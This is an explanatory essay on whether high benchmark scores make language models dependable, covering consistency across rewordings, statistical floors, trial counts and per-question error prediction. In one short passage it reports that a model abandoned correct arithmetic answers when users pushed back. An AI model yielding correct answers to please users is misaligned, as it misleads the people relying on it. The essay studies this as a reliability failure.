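A high exam score is some indirect evidence that a model's answers are stable, because more accurate models also tend to have higher strict accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording. In the October study by Faghih and colleagues, ranking all the models by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by strict accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.93 depending on the benchmark.

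Among models with similar scores, accuracy is a much worse guide to strict accuracy. The study included 164 pairs of models whose accuracies were within 3 points of each other. In 143 of these pairs, the models differed more in strict accuracy than in ordinary accuracy, and in 40 pairs the more accurate model had the lower strict accuracy. On school mathematics, four models within 2.8 points of each other in accuracy differed by up to 11.1 points in strict accuracy. An exam score can therefore help a buyer rule out a weak model, but not choose between two models with similar scores.

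Models vary even more in how they respond to a challenge. Claude Opus 5 kept its moral verdicts when users objected, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers to arithmetic problems more readily than wrong ones when users stated a contrary opinion. The third premise is closest to true for the best models on easy questions. There is little evidence either way on questions that are hard for those models.

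Part of the conclusion still holds despite these problems. On tasks like those in the exam, a model with a high score makes few errors when asked once. But the difficulty of a task doesn't predict well where the errors will be. The kind of task may be a better predictor, since pictures caused 73% of the errors on Humanity's First Exam. A user can make a habit of checking anything a model has counted in a photograph, even when the counting looks easy.

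### What a high average guarantees

High average accuracy guarantees a minimum level of some kinds of dependability. If a model with average accuracy a answers each item k times independently, its average pass^k (the chance of getting all k answers right) is at least a^k. This is because p^k curves upwards as an item's success probability p increases, so variation in p around the same average cannot lower the average of p^k.

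Users don't usually repeat a question word for word, so a floor for variants is more useful. Suppose each item comes in k variants, such as different wordings, and the model's accuracy is a on each variant. In any one variant, the model fails a share 1 − a of the items. The failures do most damage when each variant trips the model on different items, and then they spoil k(1 − a) of the items altogether. So

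1 − k(1 − a) ≤ share of items right in every variant ≤ a

A model that answers 100 items with 90% accuracy in each of four wordings gets ten items wrong per wording. It gets 90 items right in all four wordings if the same ten fail every time, but only 60 if no item fails twice. This minimum is lower across different wordings than across repeated runs of the same wording because a model may have a different weak wording for each item.

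| Average accuracy | Floor for 4 repeats | Floor for 4 variants | Floor for 20 repeats | Floor for 20 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.6% | 60% | 12.2% | 0% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 80% | 35.8% | 0% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 96% | 81.8% | 80% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 98.0% | 98% |

An average accuracy of 90% guarantees too little consistency to be reassuring. At 99%, even the most erratic model must get at least about 96% of the items right on all four attempts or in all four variants.

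The guarantee applies only to the conditions included in the average. If the exam used one wording and accuracy was lower with others, the floor for variants would no longer hold. Rewording usually changes average accuracy by less than 5 points, but a 5-point drop would raise the error rate of a model at 99% from 1% to 6%. There is also no floor for accuracy after a user objects unless somebody has measured that too, because a model could score 99% and still abandon every right answer when challenged. The score also provides no guarantee for tasks unlike those in the exam.

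### How many trials it takes

The guarantee also assumes that a is known, but testers can only estimate it from a limited number of trials. Even a perfect record leaves room for failures. If a model fails at a rate f, its chance of getting through n random, independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The largest f that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time is the one for which

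(1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a model that passes 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. At that rate, a clinic that asked the model 200 questions a day would get about two wrong answers daily. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and to lower it to 0.01%, about 30,000.

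The trials must also be independent and come from the tasks the model will be used for. If a tester gets 300 trials by asking 75 questions four times each, only 75 questions are independent, and by the same rule, questions that the model always fails could make up about 4% of the field. A single failure in 300 independent trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

### Predicting success question by question

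Users would not need the second premise if they had another way to tell which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues developed their rubrics partly for this purpose. For each of 15 models and each of the 18 demands, they plotted the share of right answers at every level of demand and fitted an S-shaped curve. They defined the model's ability on that demand as the level at which the curve passes 50%.

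A question's ratings can then be compared with a model's abilities. If a model's abilities on four of the scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is 2. With difficulty rated on 18 scales instead of one, it is no longer surprising when a model solves a hard mathematics problem and fails an easier history question.

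An ability of 4 still means getting only half of the level-4 questions right. If the curve is 1 / (1 + e^(s × (level − ability))), where s is its steepness, then success reaches 99% at

level = ability − 4.6 / s

For a model with an ability of 4 and a steep curve (s = 2), that is level 1.7. With a flatter curve (s = 1), the formula gives −0.6, which is below the bottom of the scale. Even at level 0, that model is right only 98% of the time. Zhou's team found steep curves for the ability to search through information and much flatter ones for knowledge of the social sciences. Two models with the same ability can therefore be dependable over quite different ranges.

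To predict single answers, the researchers trained a separate program for each model on the ratings of each question, plus a rating of how hard it is to guess the answer. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

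| What the prediction uses | Kinds of question seen in training | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the rubrics | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Numerical summary of the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Language model trained on the question's text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Model's average accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average scores 0.5 because it gives every question the same chance of success, so it can't separate the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong. The ratings do much better, and their advantage over the other methods grows as the questions become less familiar.

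Predictions of which answers are wrong are still a long way from making a model dependable. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, got 15.7% of the questions wrong. Suppose a person checks the 20% of its answers predicted to be riskiest, and the predictions for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. On familiar kinds of question, where the AUROC for o1 was 0.853, the checker would see about 62% of the errors, and about 7% of the unchecked answers would still be wrong. On a new benchmark, where the AUROC was 0.710, the checker would see about 42% of the errors, and 11% to 12% of the unchecked answers would be wrong. A random 20% of the answers would include only about 20% of the errors.

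Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In the preprint, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar questions, which isn't the share of correct predictions. If Microsoft's 88% comes from that figure, about 83% of the predictions would be correct under the bell-curve assumption. Always predicting success would be correct for 71% of the questions, the share GPT-4o got right.

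The rubrics cover only text, so they can't yet predict the errors the newest models make on pictures. Each prediction also applies to only one attempt at one wording of a question. A predicted 90% chance of success doesn't show whether the other 10% depends on the wording, on chance or on some feature of the question that the ratings missed.

### The reply that dependability can be measured

A defender of the models can give up the argument from exam scores and measure dependability directly. Testers could repeat questions, reword them and object to the answers, then report how often the model stays right. This tests what the second and third premises assume instead of relying on them. Faghih's team found that testing two wordings need not take more answers than an ordinary exam.

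Models are easier than people to test on large numbers of questions. A physician given 3,000 random cases would tire or remember earlier ones, but a model can answer 3,000 questions in an afternoon with no memory of the previous ones. If a program can mark the answers, a model's dependability could be better documented than any human expert's. An expert who had to mark them would need 250 hours at five minutes per answer.

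Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, review how engineers can measure a model's reliability within a larger system. Their main example is a 2023 experiment by other researchers, in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks and a separate copy of GPT-4 judged whether the plans would work. The judge was right about 61 of 100 plans, but that average hides how rarely it caught mistakes. It accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans and rejected only seven of the 45 invalid ones.

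Their review also describes several ways in which such measurements can mislead:

- An estimate holds only for the model, the machine and the kinds of input that produced it, so a tester has to repeat the measurement after an update.
- A system sees results only for the answers it uses or checks. If it stops checking once the answers look good, it won't notice when they get worse.
- Models may share errors, so one model's approval can make another look more reliable than it is.
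- An average error hides errors that are rare but large.

The first of these limits matters more for models than for people. A physician's record from last year is good evidence of how she will perform this year, but a developer may replace a model within months, and the new version may have different weak spots.

Users could also learn from experience which tasks a language model does reliably, as people do with colleagues. But Gans derives a theoretical limit on how fast they can learn this. Learning is slow even for a sophisticated user when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks.

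For errors that matter even when they are rare, Samani and Atkeson recommend a check that doesn't depend on the model. In the blocks task, a program that encodes the rules can reject every invalid plan, however often the model produces one. No such program exists for most questions people ask experts, and for those the review suggests limiting the risk instead. It describes KnowNo, a robot planner in which a language model scores the possible next actions. The designers first test the planner on instructions whose right action is known and use the results to set a threshold. On new instructions, the actions that score above the threshold include the right one with a probability the user has chosen. If only one action passes, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks the user.

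KnowNo's guarantee can hold even if the model has a low average or fails on some easy instructions, but it depends on new instructions resembling the ones used to set the threshold. The argument from exam scores similarly depends on the exam sampling the tasks of the field.
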